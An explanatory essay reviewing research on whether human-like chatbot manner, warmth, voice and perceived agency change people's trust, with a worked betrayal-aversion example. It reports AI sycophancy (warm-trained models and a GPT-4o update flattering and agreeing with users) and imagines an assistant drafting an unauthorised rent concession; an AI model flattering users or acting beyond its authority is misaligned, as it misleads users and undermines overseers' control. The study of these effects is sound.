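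Retraining can damage a model in many ways, so the researchers had to show that warmth was responsible for the added errors. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but after adjusting for length, their error rate was still 6.99 points higher. The strongest evidence came from retraining three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower.

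Developers can also instruct a chatbot to be warm instead of retraining it. Ibrahim and colleagues tried this with two models and also found a loss of accuracy, though it was smaller and less consistent.

The researchers explain their result by noting that people soften hard truths and tell white lies to keep a relationship pleasant. Warm language and accommodating behaviour probably occur together in the human writing that models learn from, so training a model to be warmer may also make it more accommodating. This is plausible, and it fits the larger errors with sad users. But the experiment doesn't rule out training a model to be both kind and accurate, and a developer who knows about the problem might do so. All five models date from 2024, and commercial developers may use methods quite unlike the one tested. The researchers measured the models' answers, not people's trust in them, so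 the conclusion that warmth misleads people also depends on experiments such as those on Aida and the multiple-choice chatbot.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the new version flattered users and endorsed their ideas too readily. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Some of that feedback came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which record whether a user liked a reply at the time, not whether it was right. Training a system on such approval can easily end up rewarding agreement.

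Critics of human-like design can cite this episode as a case in which pleasing people conflicted with informing them. But it also counts slightly against them, because many users noticed the flattery, found it absurd and complained. Similarly, one participant in Rahman and Desai's experiment was put off by a chatbot that behaved like a cheerleader. Crude flattery may put people on their guard. Critics would worry more about milder flattery that nobody remarks on, and the complaints can't show how common that is.

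### Voice, pronouns and speed

The Aida experiment changed several features together, so it can't show whether the small talk, the memory or the gradual typing caused the extra trust. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) isolated two other features, a voice and the word "I". Several of the researchers work at Google. They showed 1,485 American adults 20 prepared questions on health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, with answers that appeared to come from a language model. Some people only read the answers, and others also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

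In all age groups, the voice made the system seem slightly more human-like and its answers seem slightly more accurate (the odds ratio for the accuracy ratings was 1.12). The voice did not change how risky people thought the answers were or how likely they were to say they would check them elsewhere.

Saying "I" instead of "the system" had no detectable effect on any of these ratings. Cohn and colleagues point out that people may have stopped noticing an introduction repeated 20 times. A chatbot that says "I" throughout a long conversation and claims to have opinions and memories might affect people differently.

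Age mattered more than either feature. The researchers compared Generation Z (aged 18 to 26), Millennials (27 to 42), Generation X (43 to 57) and Baby Boomers (58 to 77), with these results relative to the average of all four groups:

| Generation | How human-like the system seemed | Overall trustworthiness | Accuracy of its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation Z | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Millennials | Higher | No reliable difference | Higher |
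| Generation X | No reliable difference | Higher | Higher |
| Baby Boomers | Higher | No reliable difference | Lower |

The Baby Boomers saw the system as more human-like than average but its answers as less accurate, which counts against the idea that seeing a system as human-like leads directly to believing its answers. The Millennials' higher score for human-likeness was no longer reliable after the researchers controlled for education, race, ethnicity and gender. Older people were more likely than younger ones to say they would check answers about health and medication, but less likely to say so about cooking, travel and careers. Cohn and colleagues suggest that older adults have more illnesses and take more medicines, so a wrong answer on those subjects could do them more harm.

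Every answer in this experiment was accurate, so the people who heard a voice and gave higher ratings were closer to the truth, and the sceptical Generation Z participants were further from it. On its own, this result supports the defenders of human-like design as much as its critics. The critics can reply that the voice would have sounded just as good reading out a falsehood, which is probably true, but the experiment did not test this.

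The effect of manner on trust also varies in other research. Reani and colleagues changed an investment adviser's picture, name and writing style without reliably changing trust, and a study in ten countries found no overall effect of human-like design on trust. The critics could still be right if not every friendly feature raises everyone's trust, but these results limit how far they can generalise from Aida.

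People also take a quick answer as a sign of confidence. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked participants to watch either people or AI systems make decisions and judge how confident each one was. Participants judged both to be more confident when they answered quickly, even when this was not justified. This inference is often sensible with people, because someone who knows the answer doesn't need to stop and think, but a chatbot's speed may depend on how busy the company's computers are or how long the reply is.

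The finding seems to conflict with the Aida experiment, in which people trusted the assistant that typed gradually more than the one that replied instantly. Aida's slow typing came with small talk and a good memory, which may have mattered more. Speed may also make a system look sure of itself while slowness makes it look human, and either impression could raise trust. People can learn little from the pace of a reply about whether it is correct.

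### Remedies and their costs

One obvious remedy is to make chatbots sound less human, with fewer claims to feelings, less small talk and no simulated typing. The evidence suggests that developers would have to choose carefully which features to remove. In Cohn and colleagues' experiment, replacing "I" with "the system" changed nothing, while removing the voice would have made the answers seem slightly less accurate.

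A colder manner may also encourage undeserved trust. In Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *AI expert shares how to build a sharper mind* (2026), Sundar describes a positive counterpart to the negative machine heuristic, in which people assume that machines are objective, accurate, unbiased and unable to gossip about them. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 291 American adults, this assumption predicted how much people trusted fact-checkers. A health assistant that sounds like an instrument might therefore lose trust based on charm but gain some based on apparent objectivity, and it would deserve neither if it recommended ginger for cancer.

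Another remedy is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 covered services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. It would have required providers to make clear to users that they were talking to AI, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use.

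Requirements of this kind address deception and emotional dependence more directly than they address wrong answers. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, and Nadia has never thought that her assistant was a person. Reminding her that it is a program would not help her find the replies that contain mistakes. A definition based on emotional interaction might not even cover a polite email assistant, whose manner could still lead her to check less.

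Disclosure can also reduce trust in accurate information. Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, showed public health messages to 1,500 people. Saying at the outset that AI had written the messages made them less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information, but disclosure protected the credibility of the institution that sent them. These were written announcements, so the size of the effect may not carry over to chatbots. But like charm, an AI label affects people's trust in good and bad messages alike.

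Opponents of restrictions add that conversation with chatbots can be useful. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes experiments with 1,514 Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Some of them talked to DebunkBot, a chatbot that asks people for their reasons, responds with evidence and admits when there is too little evidence to settle a point. The researchers concluded that such conversations can counter conspiracy theories while they are still forming. A rule that made chatbots less willing to engage with people might reduce this benefit.

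It is less clear that the benefit depends on seeming human. ScienceUpFirst describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which conversations with a language model weakened false beliefs whether participants thought they were talking to a human or to AI. This suggests that participants were persuaded mostly by the arguments. If so, developers could perhaps remove some human-like features without losing much of the benefit. But falsehoods might also remain persuasive without those features, in which case restricting them would not address the source of the persuasion.

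Some proposals deal with accuracy more directly. Bailey recommends that AI systems show their sources and express uncertainty, and that companies face consequences when their systems give wrong answers with great confidence. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest retesting a model after changing its personality, and including sad or mistaken users in the tests, because plain questions alone would miss much of the damage. Research on overly agreeable chatbots, reported by Penn State, suggests giving users more control over how a model uses personal context.

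Chatbots' accuracy could improve a lot without any change in their manner. In other work announced by Penn State, researchers found that AI responses to healthcare questions were nearly 76% accurate. At that rate, a user who believes every answer will be misled about one time in four, however the chatbot speaks.

A useful design for Nadia might mark every reply that mentions money and cite the lease clause it relies on. She would then focus on the messages most likely to be wrong, though she would still have to read the clause in the lease.

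## The case that people go by perceived ability, not manner

Some researchers think that trust in a system depends on whether people believe it can do the job and shares their aims, while a friendly manner changes how the system feels to use. They doubt that a friendly manner makes people trust a system more, which defenders and critics of human-like design both assume. Defenders and critics disagree about whether the system deserves the extra trust.

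If they are right, Nadia may enjoy her assistant's courtesy, and even chat with it, without becoming more willing to let it send emails. She will base that decision on its record with repair appointments and on whether it would look after the agency's interests when a tenant pushes for a refund, so she would give a curt assistant with the same record the same permission.

If people go by perceived ability, making a good system charming would achieve little, and charm would do less harm than critics fear. People could still trust the wrong systems, because they have to guess at a system's ability and aims and can guess badly.

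### A trust game with a chatbot

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested the assumption in two experiments. They all worked at Google, which sells chatbots, at the time.

In the first experiment, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted in their own languages with GPT-4o, which they knew was a chatbot, for about four minutes on harmless subjects such as food. Almost 68% found it somewhat or completely human-like, and 75% rated it as conscious. But when the researchers asked what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% mentioned how well it understood their point of view, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. A rating scale may prompt people to agree with an idea they would not have thought of themselves. The percentages for the written answers are rough,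 because a language model sorted the answers and even the human coders often disagreed about the categories.

People also liked the idea of a more human-like chatbot. About 76% said they would prefer one next time.

The second experiment tested whether people would trust such a chatbot more. It had 2,400 participants, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers varied the chatbot's presentation and sociability separately, which made four versions with about 600 users each. The human-like versions had a human emoji and a local first name (Alex in English), wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of their replies. The plain versions had a robot emoji and gave quick, even, neutral replies. The sociable versions were warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The unsociable versions kept to facts and the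 task.

After the chat, each participant played the trust game with the chatbot for real money and decided how many of 100 points to send it.

On a five-point scale of human-likeness, people rated the most human-like version 0.386 points higher than the plainest one. Changing only the presentation or only the sociability had about half that effect. The most human-like version also scored higher on qualities such as warmth, empathy and personality, but not on intelligence or competence.

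It did not receive more money. The average amounts sent to the two differed by 0.002 standard deviations. An experiment that is too small can miss a real effect, so the researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out an effect of a given size. They set the limit at 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. With about 600 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.1, so they could rule out an effect that large, though a smaller one remains possible. If the standard deviation were 30 points, for example, the limit would be 6 points out of 100.

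The human-like design changed how people chatted, but they were no more generous with their points. Users of the most human-like version sent more messages than users of the plainest one, with a standardised difference of 0.25. The chatbot also wrote more, although nobody had told it to, so some of the increase may be people replying to a wordier partner.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because people's views of the chatbot's competence, and of whether it shared their goals, did not change. This explanation fits the data, but they did not test it. A test would have varied how competent the chatbot seemed, or how much it seemed to share people's goals, and measured whether the amount of money people entrusted to it changed.

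The game's setup may also have favoured the result. The researchers told participants that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points. Someone who believes this has a good reason to ignore its charm, even if they might be swayed by a friendly assistant at work. The game also tests whether a partner will share, which has little to do with ability, so its result is better evidence about perceived aims than about perceived competence.

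The most human-like version reliably seemed more human-like in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. The comparison of average money sent therefore also includes many people to whom that version may have seemed barely more human-like.

In Brazil, human-like design also increased people's reported trust, their wish to use the chatbot again and how much they saw it as a possible friend. In Japan, the version with human-like presentation but no added sociability lowered all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues rightly call these results exploratory. With about 100 people per version in each country, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 or more, twice the smallest difference their main test could detect. They also compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, and about five of those 108 comparisons would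 pass the usual test of significance by chance alone.

The participants used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is sociable by default, so even the plainest chatbot may have been fairly pleasant. They talked to it once, for about five minutes at most, about subjects where a mistake would not have mattered. The experiment gives good evidence that a name, an emoji and some warmth don't make people much more generous to a chatbot they have just met. It can't show what would happen after three months of friendly emails, or with a chatbot that gives medical advice.

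### Intelligence, feelings and advice

Taking advice depends on ability more directly than sharing points does. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) examined which beliefs about ChatGPT's mind went with taking its advice. Its 410 American participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice came from people who had taken the same quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy. It was right about 62% of the time, almost exactly as often as the participants were.

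Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. Ten, such as memory, planning and reasoning, concerned intelligence, and ten, such as fear, happiness and guilt, concerned experience. Half the participants did this before the quiz and half afterwards. On average they gave ChatGPT 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

The advice contradicted people's first answers on 39% of the questions, and they switched on 58% of those. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often, by about 3 percentage points for each extra 10 points of rated intelligence. People who thought it more capable of feelings switched slightly less often, though this link was weaker. The researchers suggest that an emotional machine may seem volatile or biased, and so a poor source of facts.

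People who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not take more of it. The correlation between consciousness ratings and switching was slightly negative (−0.10), and the analysis gave strong evidence against a positive one. A researcher who had used only a questionnaire would have concluded that people who believe the machine is conscious trust it more.

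This supports the view that people go by perceived ability, but it doesn't show that they judge ability well. Participants who received more accurate advice neither followed it more nor rated ChatGPT as more intelligent, even when they rated it after the quiz. They seem to have relied on an impression they already had. Their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones. They had little chance to learn how accurate the advice was, since few people know whether Colombia has more inhabitants than Germany, and they faced no penalty for a wrong answer.

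The researchers also measured beliefs about intelligence without changing them. Being unsure of their geography, or using ChatGPT every day and liking it, might lead people both to rate it highly and to follow it. The result might not carry over to questions about a marriage or a bereavement, where Colombatto and colleagues expect that a capacity for emotion might matter more.

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) followed Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in dividing trust into ability, integrity and benevolence. They asked 270 American Reddit users to install a browser extension that showed an AI assistant beside a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines. For some participants, the assistant only summarised the post. For others, it also tagged the post's topic and checked its facts. Half of each group also saw a short explanation of the assistant's output. Participants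 then rated how intelligent and human-like the assistant seemed and how far they trusted it.

Each figure below is the difference in trust, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the impression on the left, with the other impression held constant.

| Impression of the assistant | Trust in its ability | Trust in its integrity | Trust in its benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
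| Intelligent | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Human-like | 0.02 (not reliable) | 0.07 (not reliable) | 0.34 |

Mao and colleagues found that people who saw the assistant as more human-like were more likely to think it had their interests at heart. Once the researchers controlled for how intelligent the assistant seemed, these people were no more likely to think it capable. If this pattern holds generally, a person who sees Nadia's assistant as almost human might believe it cares about her without believing it can calculate a deposit.

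The figure of 0.65 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scales for intelligence and ability measured nearly the same thing. The first covered whether the assistant was competent or incompetent, and the second covered whether it had the expertise to analyse the post. Mao and colleagues themselves advise caution about the link between the two.

In their experiment, an assistant with three functions also seemed more versatile than one with a single function, but not reliably more intelligent or trustworthy. Explaining the assistant's output made no reliable difference either. Even if trust follows perceived ability, developers may not increase trust by listing more features.

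Other evidence suggests that people go by warmth as well as ability, at least when they report their trust. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, analysed more than 2,000 conversations between people and language models. Competence, warmth and cognitive empathy (how well the model seemed to understand what the user was thinking) all predicted trust. Competence did not predict how human-like the model seemed.

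### What makes a system seem able or well-meaning

People can't observe ability and aims directly, so this view needs an explanation of how they infer them. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) examined this question in nine studies with 3,300 participants. McKee works at the AI company DeepMind. When people described systems such as Siri, Netflix's film recommendations and the Go program AlphaGo in their own words, they wrote slightly more about competence than about warmth. Research on how people judge each other usually finds the reverse.

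Two of the studies used short stories about invented systems. In one, some participants read about a game-playing system that found it rewarding to help a partner win, and others read about one that found it rewarding to beat its opponents. Participants thought the system built to help shared more of their interests, and the more they thought so, the warmer they found it. In the other study, the system either waited for instructions or acted without them. Participants saw the system that acted without instructions as more autonomous, and the more autonomous it seemed, the more competent they judged it.

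The last study put money at stake. Each of 1,040 people played two rounds of a game with an AI agent. In every round both players received 10 tokens and chose how many to transfer, and each transferred token became five for the partner:

tokens at the end = 10 − tokens sent + 5 × tokens received

Each player finished with 50 tokens if both sent everything, and 10 if both kept everything. A player who sent all 10 to a partner who sent none finished with nothing, while the partner had 60. Each token was worth one cent.

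Before playing, participants read about the agent, including how much its rewards depended on their score. The more its interests matched theirs, the warmer they rated it, with averages of 2.26, 2.80 and 3.08 for low, moderate and high alignment. In the first round, people who found the agent warmer sent it more tokens, while ratings of its competence did not predict how much they sent. In the second round, both ratings predicted the amount, but warmth was the better predictor.

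This result can fit with the idea that people go by ability rather than manner, because the agents did not chat or make jokes. Participants called an agent warm largely because of what they had learned about its rewards and how it played, so "warm" meant something close to "on my side". The agent only had to decide how much to share, so people could sensibly ignore its competence. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' game, by contrast, friendly conversation made the chatbot seem warmer but did not make people think it shared their goals, and they sent it no more money. The two experiments differ in many ways, but together they suggest that warmth affects what people risk mainly when they take it as a sign of the system's aims.

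McKee and colleagues also found that a feature unrelated to skill can affect how competent people think an agent is. Some participants had to click a button before the agent would choose, while others had an agent that started by itself. Participants rated the self-starting agents as more competent, 3.68 against 3.36. If this applies to assistants, Nadia's would look more competent once she turned on the setting that lets it send emails she hasn't read, and she would stop seeing its mistakes at the same time.

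Researchers can also test whether trust depends on human qualities by comparing machines with people who perform equally well. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 such studies and pooled the results of 146. In each study, participants dealt with either a human or an artificial partner, such as a robot or chatbot, in the same role.

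On average, people relied on or took risks with artificial partners about as much as with human ones. The standardised difference was −0.020, with an uncertainty range of −0.16 to 0.12. Reported trust was slightly lower for machines (−0.109), though this difference could be due to chance. Human partners had no clear advantage in trust, as one would expect if people cared mostly about performance.

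However, participants rated the machines as less likeable (−0.352) and less competent (−0.457) than humans who had done equally well. If trust depended only on perceived competence, people should have trusted the machines less. The figures come from partly different sets of studies, which may explain the mismatch. People may also watch what a partner does when they have to rely on it, but fall back on a general opinion of machines when they fill in a rating scale.

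Competence ratings varied with looks. In studies where the human and the machine looked different, the machine was rated less competent, with an effect of −0.614. Where they looked the same, the effect was −0.170 and no longer reliable. Because this compares different studies, something other than looks could explain the gap. But if looking human does make a machine seem more capable, a human-like design could raise trust by raising perceived ability, and manner and ability would not be fully separate explanations.

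The studies in the synthesis appeared between 2003 and 2024. Most of the machines in them followed fixed rules, used older kinds of machine learning or had a hidden human operator, and none used generative AI. People who have used a capable chatbot for years may now judge machines differently.

### Why other studies find that human-likeness goes with trust

Many researchers have found the link that these experiments did not. The meta-analysis of 62 studies by Zhou and colleagues reports a moderate positive correlation between human-like features and trust. *Talking body* describes two earlier meta-analyses, covering 78 studies of robots and 108 samples of customers, that also found a positive effect. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a 2025 review, includes four articles on the question, and all four report that patients trust human-like systems more.

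Perhaps people express trust more freely when they risk nothing by doing so. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 recent studies, 24 of which measured trust only by asking people about it. Such studies can produce very large effects. In *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, 80 people rated medical chatbots that varied in how human they looked and whether they replied with empathy. Appearance accounted for about 90% of the variation in trust that remained after removing the other influences in the analysis. But each person rated every version, so the differences were hard to miss and participants could easily have guessed what the researchers expected.

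The quiz about populations is a fairer test of this explanation, because the same people reported their trust and took or refused advice. Their belief in ChatGPT's consciousness correlated with the trust they reported but not with whether they took the advice. Colombatto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which human-likeness also affected reported trust more than behaviour. So the way researchers measure trust probably explains some of the conflict, but it can't explain all of it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no overall rise in reported trust either, and in the multiple-choice experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a warm chatbot changed which answers people gave.

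Another explanation is that many positive results are only correlations. An impression of intelligence, for example, may make a system seem both more human and more trustworthy. Mao and colleagues' results fit this possibility, because human-likeness was no longer associated with trust in the assistant's ability once they controlled for perceived intelligence.

Reani and colleagues tested this explanation most directly in their financial experiment. Participants who found the adviser more human-like trusted it more, but changing its manner did not reliably change their trust. Both comparisons used the same measure of trust, so the discrepancy can't come from a difference between what people say and what they do. Abramson and colleagues found a similar split between studies. Experiments that changed human-like features had mixed results, often with no effect on trust, but in a study of people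 who already used a voice assistant, those who saw it as more human-like trusted its integrity more.

The explanation that people go by perceived ability has the best support, but some randomised experiments find that manner matters. In the Penn State experiment, people trusted a chatty health assistant more than an impersonal one, even though both gave false information.

The evidence mostly suggests that seeming human does not affect trust more in robots than in text chatbots, even though a body or a face is more striking than an emoji. The meta-analysis of 62 studies found a stronger link for software than for robots. In the robot experiment reported in *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, people who found the robot warmer expected to trust it more, but finding it more human-like made no reliable difference once the analysis included warmth. One study in Abramson and colleagues'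 review compared text, speech and an embodied character, and its participants trusted text most because it was easiest to take in. However, the sample was tiny, and the study tested a health-care interface, which may not be typical.

Culture might matter too. In the ten-country experiment, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the same chatbot as more human-like (3.98 out of 5 on average) than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did (3.29). Those ratings don't show whether seeing a chatbot as human-like makes people trust it, but the Brazilian and Japanese results hint that this effect also differs between countries. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues speculate that Japanese users, who are more familiar with human-like machines, may expect more of them and notice when they seem inauthentic. Nobody has yet confirmed the difference in trust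 effects or this explanation in a larger sample.

The task may matter more. Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth, empathy and competence had stronger effects in conversations about personal subjects, such as relationships, than about objective ones. That would help explain why feelings had no effect in a quiz about populations, and why patients might want some humanity in a health assistant. People's expectations of a system may also matter. In one experiment that Abramson and colleagues describe, warmth led to more trust than competence when a health-care chatbot seemed human, while competence led to more trust when it seemed like a machine.

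These comparisons rest largely on what people said about their trust. In the experiments above where participants had something to lose, they played for small sums, and only Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the chatbot's manner. They suggest testing human-like design where the stakes are higher, such as in attempts at persuasion or fraud. A chatbot used for fraud would probably be designed to seem capable and well-meaning as well as charming, so a test would need to vary those impressions separately.

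## How a capable but erratic system can be both trusted and feared

A person can use a system all day and still fear what it might do unsupervised. Studies of manner and perceived ability mostly test whether trust goes up or down, so they explain little about this mixture of attitudes. A fourth view is that seeing a mind in a system can raise trust and fear together. This view applies best to erratic systems, which often succeed at hard tasks but fail or misbehave in ways their users can't foresee.

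Suppose Nadia's assistant settles a quarrel between two tenants over a shared garden with a proposal she would never have thought of. A week later, it drafts an email offering another tenant a month's free rent, which nobody has authorised. On this view, because she foresaw neither, she stops seeing the assistant as a tool that follows rules and starts seeing it as something that makes its own choices. She then expects it to be capable of more. But if she thinks it chose to offer the free rent, the email feels more like a colleague letting her down than a printer malfunctioning.

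In this explanation, unpredictable behaviour makes people see a system as an agent, which makes the system seem more able but also makes its failures feel like betrayal. No published study appears to test this whole chain. Researchers have tested parts of it, and some parts have much better evidence than others.

Researchers have also measured fear in different ways. Some ask how dangerous a system seems and others how eerie it looks, while economists study how much people dislike being betrayed. These reactions need not go together. A chess program with a not-quite-human face may look eerie but seem harmless, and a self-driving lorry may seem dangerous without being eerie.

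### Why unpredictable things seem to have minds

In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley says that when your car starts, you get on with the day, but when it doesn't, "you give it a mind" and get angry at it. His theory of anthropomorphism attributes this to the wish to understand and predict things, which psychologists call effectance motivation.

Early evidence that people see more human traits in things they can't predict or control was weak. In one study, people gave more human traits, such as a conscious will, to a dog that others had rated as unpredictable than to a predictable one. People with a strong desire for control gave more of these traits to both dogs. But the dogs may have differed in other ways, such as how attractive they were. In another study, people who had no control over a set of moving marbles described them in more intentional language than people who could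 control them, but this may be only because they had more to say about the marbles.

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested the idea more directly in six studies in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*. The first four concerned uncertainty and unpredictability, starting with computers. In the fifth, the researchers gave people an incentive to predict an agent's behaviour correctly, and so a reason to understand it. All five supported the prediction that people anthropomorphise something more when they have a greater need to make sense of it. Brain scans also showed activity similar to that seen when people think about other people's minds.

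In the sixth study, participants who thought of something in human terms found it more predictable and easier to understand. This fits the theory, but it complicates the idea that an erratic system becomes frightening because it seems to have a mind. Nadia might decide that her assistant is soft-hearted and feel that the free rent makes sense. This explanation would calm her whether or not it was right, but it would be a poor guide to the next email because she would have based it on one surprising draft.

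The chain requires people to perceive agency in an unpredictable machine, but it isn't clear that those who see a mind in it see that kind of mind. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues defined anthropomorphism more broadly, as attributing a human-like mind, which includes feelings. In *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, Waytz and Young (2014) proposed that people who want mastery attend more to agency, while people who want company attend more to experience. They also noted that people who attribute one usually attribute the other. An unpredictable assistant might therefore seem moody as well as calculating, and a moody assistant might not inspire much confidence. In the quiz about populations, people who thought ChatGPT more capable of feelings took slightly less of its advice.

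### Whether people notice unpredictability

People also have to notice that a system is unpredictable. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a questionnaire to measure how far users feel able to predict what a system will do. Users rate their agreement with six statements, such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior."

The researchers say that users may fail to predict a system either because they have seen too little of it or because it behaves randomly. Nadia has read hundreds of the assistant's messages about appointments but very few about free rent, so she could get better at predicting the free-rent messages by reading more of them. But if the assistant answers the same email generously on Monday and harshly on Tuesday, reading more will show her that it varies without helping her predict which answer it will give.

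While developing their questionnaire, Schuff and colleagues asked 20 online workers what it meant to feel able to predict an AI system. Some associated a little unpredictability with a better or more powerful system. One wrote that AI had to be "just unpredictable enough and in the right way" to be likeable and worth having. Another thought that AI would become slightly unpredictable once it had conscious thought, which reverses the order in the chain by reasoning from a mind to unpredictability. A participant in an earlier group of 20 would not trust a system that behaved randomly unless the randomness was "controlled". These few remarks can't show how common the association between unpredictability and power is, or whether it changes what anyone does.

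In a later experiment, 200 people saw 20 restaurant reviews that a simple program had labelled as positive or negative, and then guessed how it would label some new ones. For some participants, the researchers had added random noise to the program's scores. The noise made people's guesses worse, but it did not make the program seem less predictable. Only 25 people saw each noisy version, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in perceived predictability. Even so, people may fail to notice randomness that makes a system harder to predict, in which case it can't lead them to see a mind in the system.

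In the same experiment, people who trusted the program more were worse at predicting it. This is a correlation, and the researchers had deliberately shown the program making many mistakes. Still, it is a reason not to treat trust as a sign that a user understands a system.

Surprises also differ in what they suggest about ability. A beginner can't predict a chess champion's next move, because the champion sees more than the beginner does, but can predict who will win. A computer that crashes at random is also unpredictable, but its crashes don't suggest ability. Nadia's assistant has surprised her in both ways, with the garden and with the rent, and an experiment that only adds random errors would capture just one of them. Randomness alone probably makes a system seem worse, but a system might seem both capable and unpredictable if some of its surprises are good.

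### How seeming to choose could raise trust and dread

The management scholars Bart Vanneste and Phanish Puranam have developed a theory of what happens once people see an AI system as an agent. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, they explain that modern AI systems learn from data, whereas older ones followed rules that a designer wrote. The newer systems are less predictable, so people are more likely to attribute intentions and free will to them. Users are also more likely to assume that a system has agency when they don't understand how it reached its answer.

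*Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency* describes three effects of perceived agency on trust. The first is that people see a more agentic system, and its designer, as more capable. Some evidence supports this. McKee and colleagues found that agents seemed more competent when they started without waiting for a click, and people who gave ChatGPT higher ratings for mental abilities such as planning and reasoning also took more of its advice. But Epley's driver doesn't think the car is better because it won't start. People can see something as an agent and still think it is incompetent. Agency probably makes a system seem more capable only when people have some other reason to think it does its job well.

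The second effect is that attention shifts from the designer to the system. If Nadia thinks of the assistant as a tool, her trust depends largely on whether the company behind it is competent and honest, but if she thinks of it as an agent, she will judge the assistant itself. INSEAD Knowledge compares this to a puppet show, where a more animated puppet makes the strings harder to notice. The shift could benefit a developer whose product had just given away a month's rent, because Nadia might blame the assistant and forget who made it.

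The third effect comes from betrayal aversion, which means disliking a loss more when a trusted agent caused it than when chance did. In *Trust, Risk and Betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) asked people how likely a good outcome had to be before they would take a gamble. People demanded better odds when another person would decide the outcome than when chance would, although the payoffs were the same. Vanneste and Puranam argue that a machine that seems to choose will provoke more of this aversion than one that doesn't.

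A newer experiment with machines gives the idea some support. In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, 2025), people played a trust game with either a person or a machine that made each choice with the same probability as people did. Participants expected similar behaviour from both but trusted the person less, even after the researchers allowed for those expectations and for attitudes to unknown odds. Software that analyses facial expressions also recorded more anger towards human partners while participants were deciding. Such software can make mistakes, but the trust result doesn't depend on it.

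The experiment compared a person with a machine, but Vanneste and Puranam's argument holds only if people also feel more betrayed by a machine that seems to choose than by one that doesn't. People might feel betrayed only by other people, however lifelike the software. People also don't always trust humans less than machines. When Zhou, Corbett and colleagues pooled studies that compared human and artificial partners, they found that people relied on both about equally. Betrayal aversion may be weak in most of those tasks, or something else may have offset it, such as a belief that people are more competent.

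### A worked example

A simple formula shows how someone can expect more from an agent and still prefer a tool:

value = p × gain − (1 − p) × (loss + betrayal cost)

Here p is Nadia's estimate of the chance of success. The betrayal cost is the extra distress she would feel if an agent caused the loss, measured on the same scale as the gain and the loss. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a user gains 10 from a success and loses 10 from a failure. She thinks a tool will succeed 80% of the time, and she wouldn't feel betrayed if it failed. Its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. She thinks an agent will succeed 90% of the time, but she would feel betrayed if it failed, which would add 30 to her loss. Its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (10 + 30) = 5. She prefers the tool, although she thinks the agent is more likely to succeed.

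She feels both more confidence and more dread with the agent than with the tool, and her choice depends on the size of each difference. With a betrayal penalty of 20, she would value the two equally. With a penalty of 30, she would choose the agent only if she thought it would succeed more than 92% of the time. Both options are worth more than zero, so she would still use the agent if the alternative were no help. A frightened user may therefore keep using a system, especially if nothing better is available.

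Feeling betrayed would matter to Nadia but would not appear in the agency's accounts. If only money matters and her estimates are right, the agent is worth 8 and the tool 6, so choosing the tool to avoid the risk of that feeling would cost her employer 2. It is fair to ask whether she should put up with the feeling for the sake of the money, but her preference for the tool is not a mistake about the odds.

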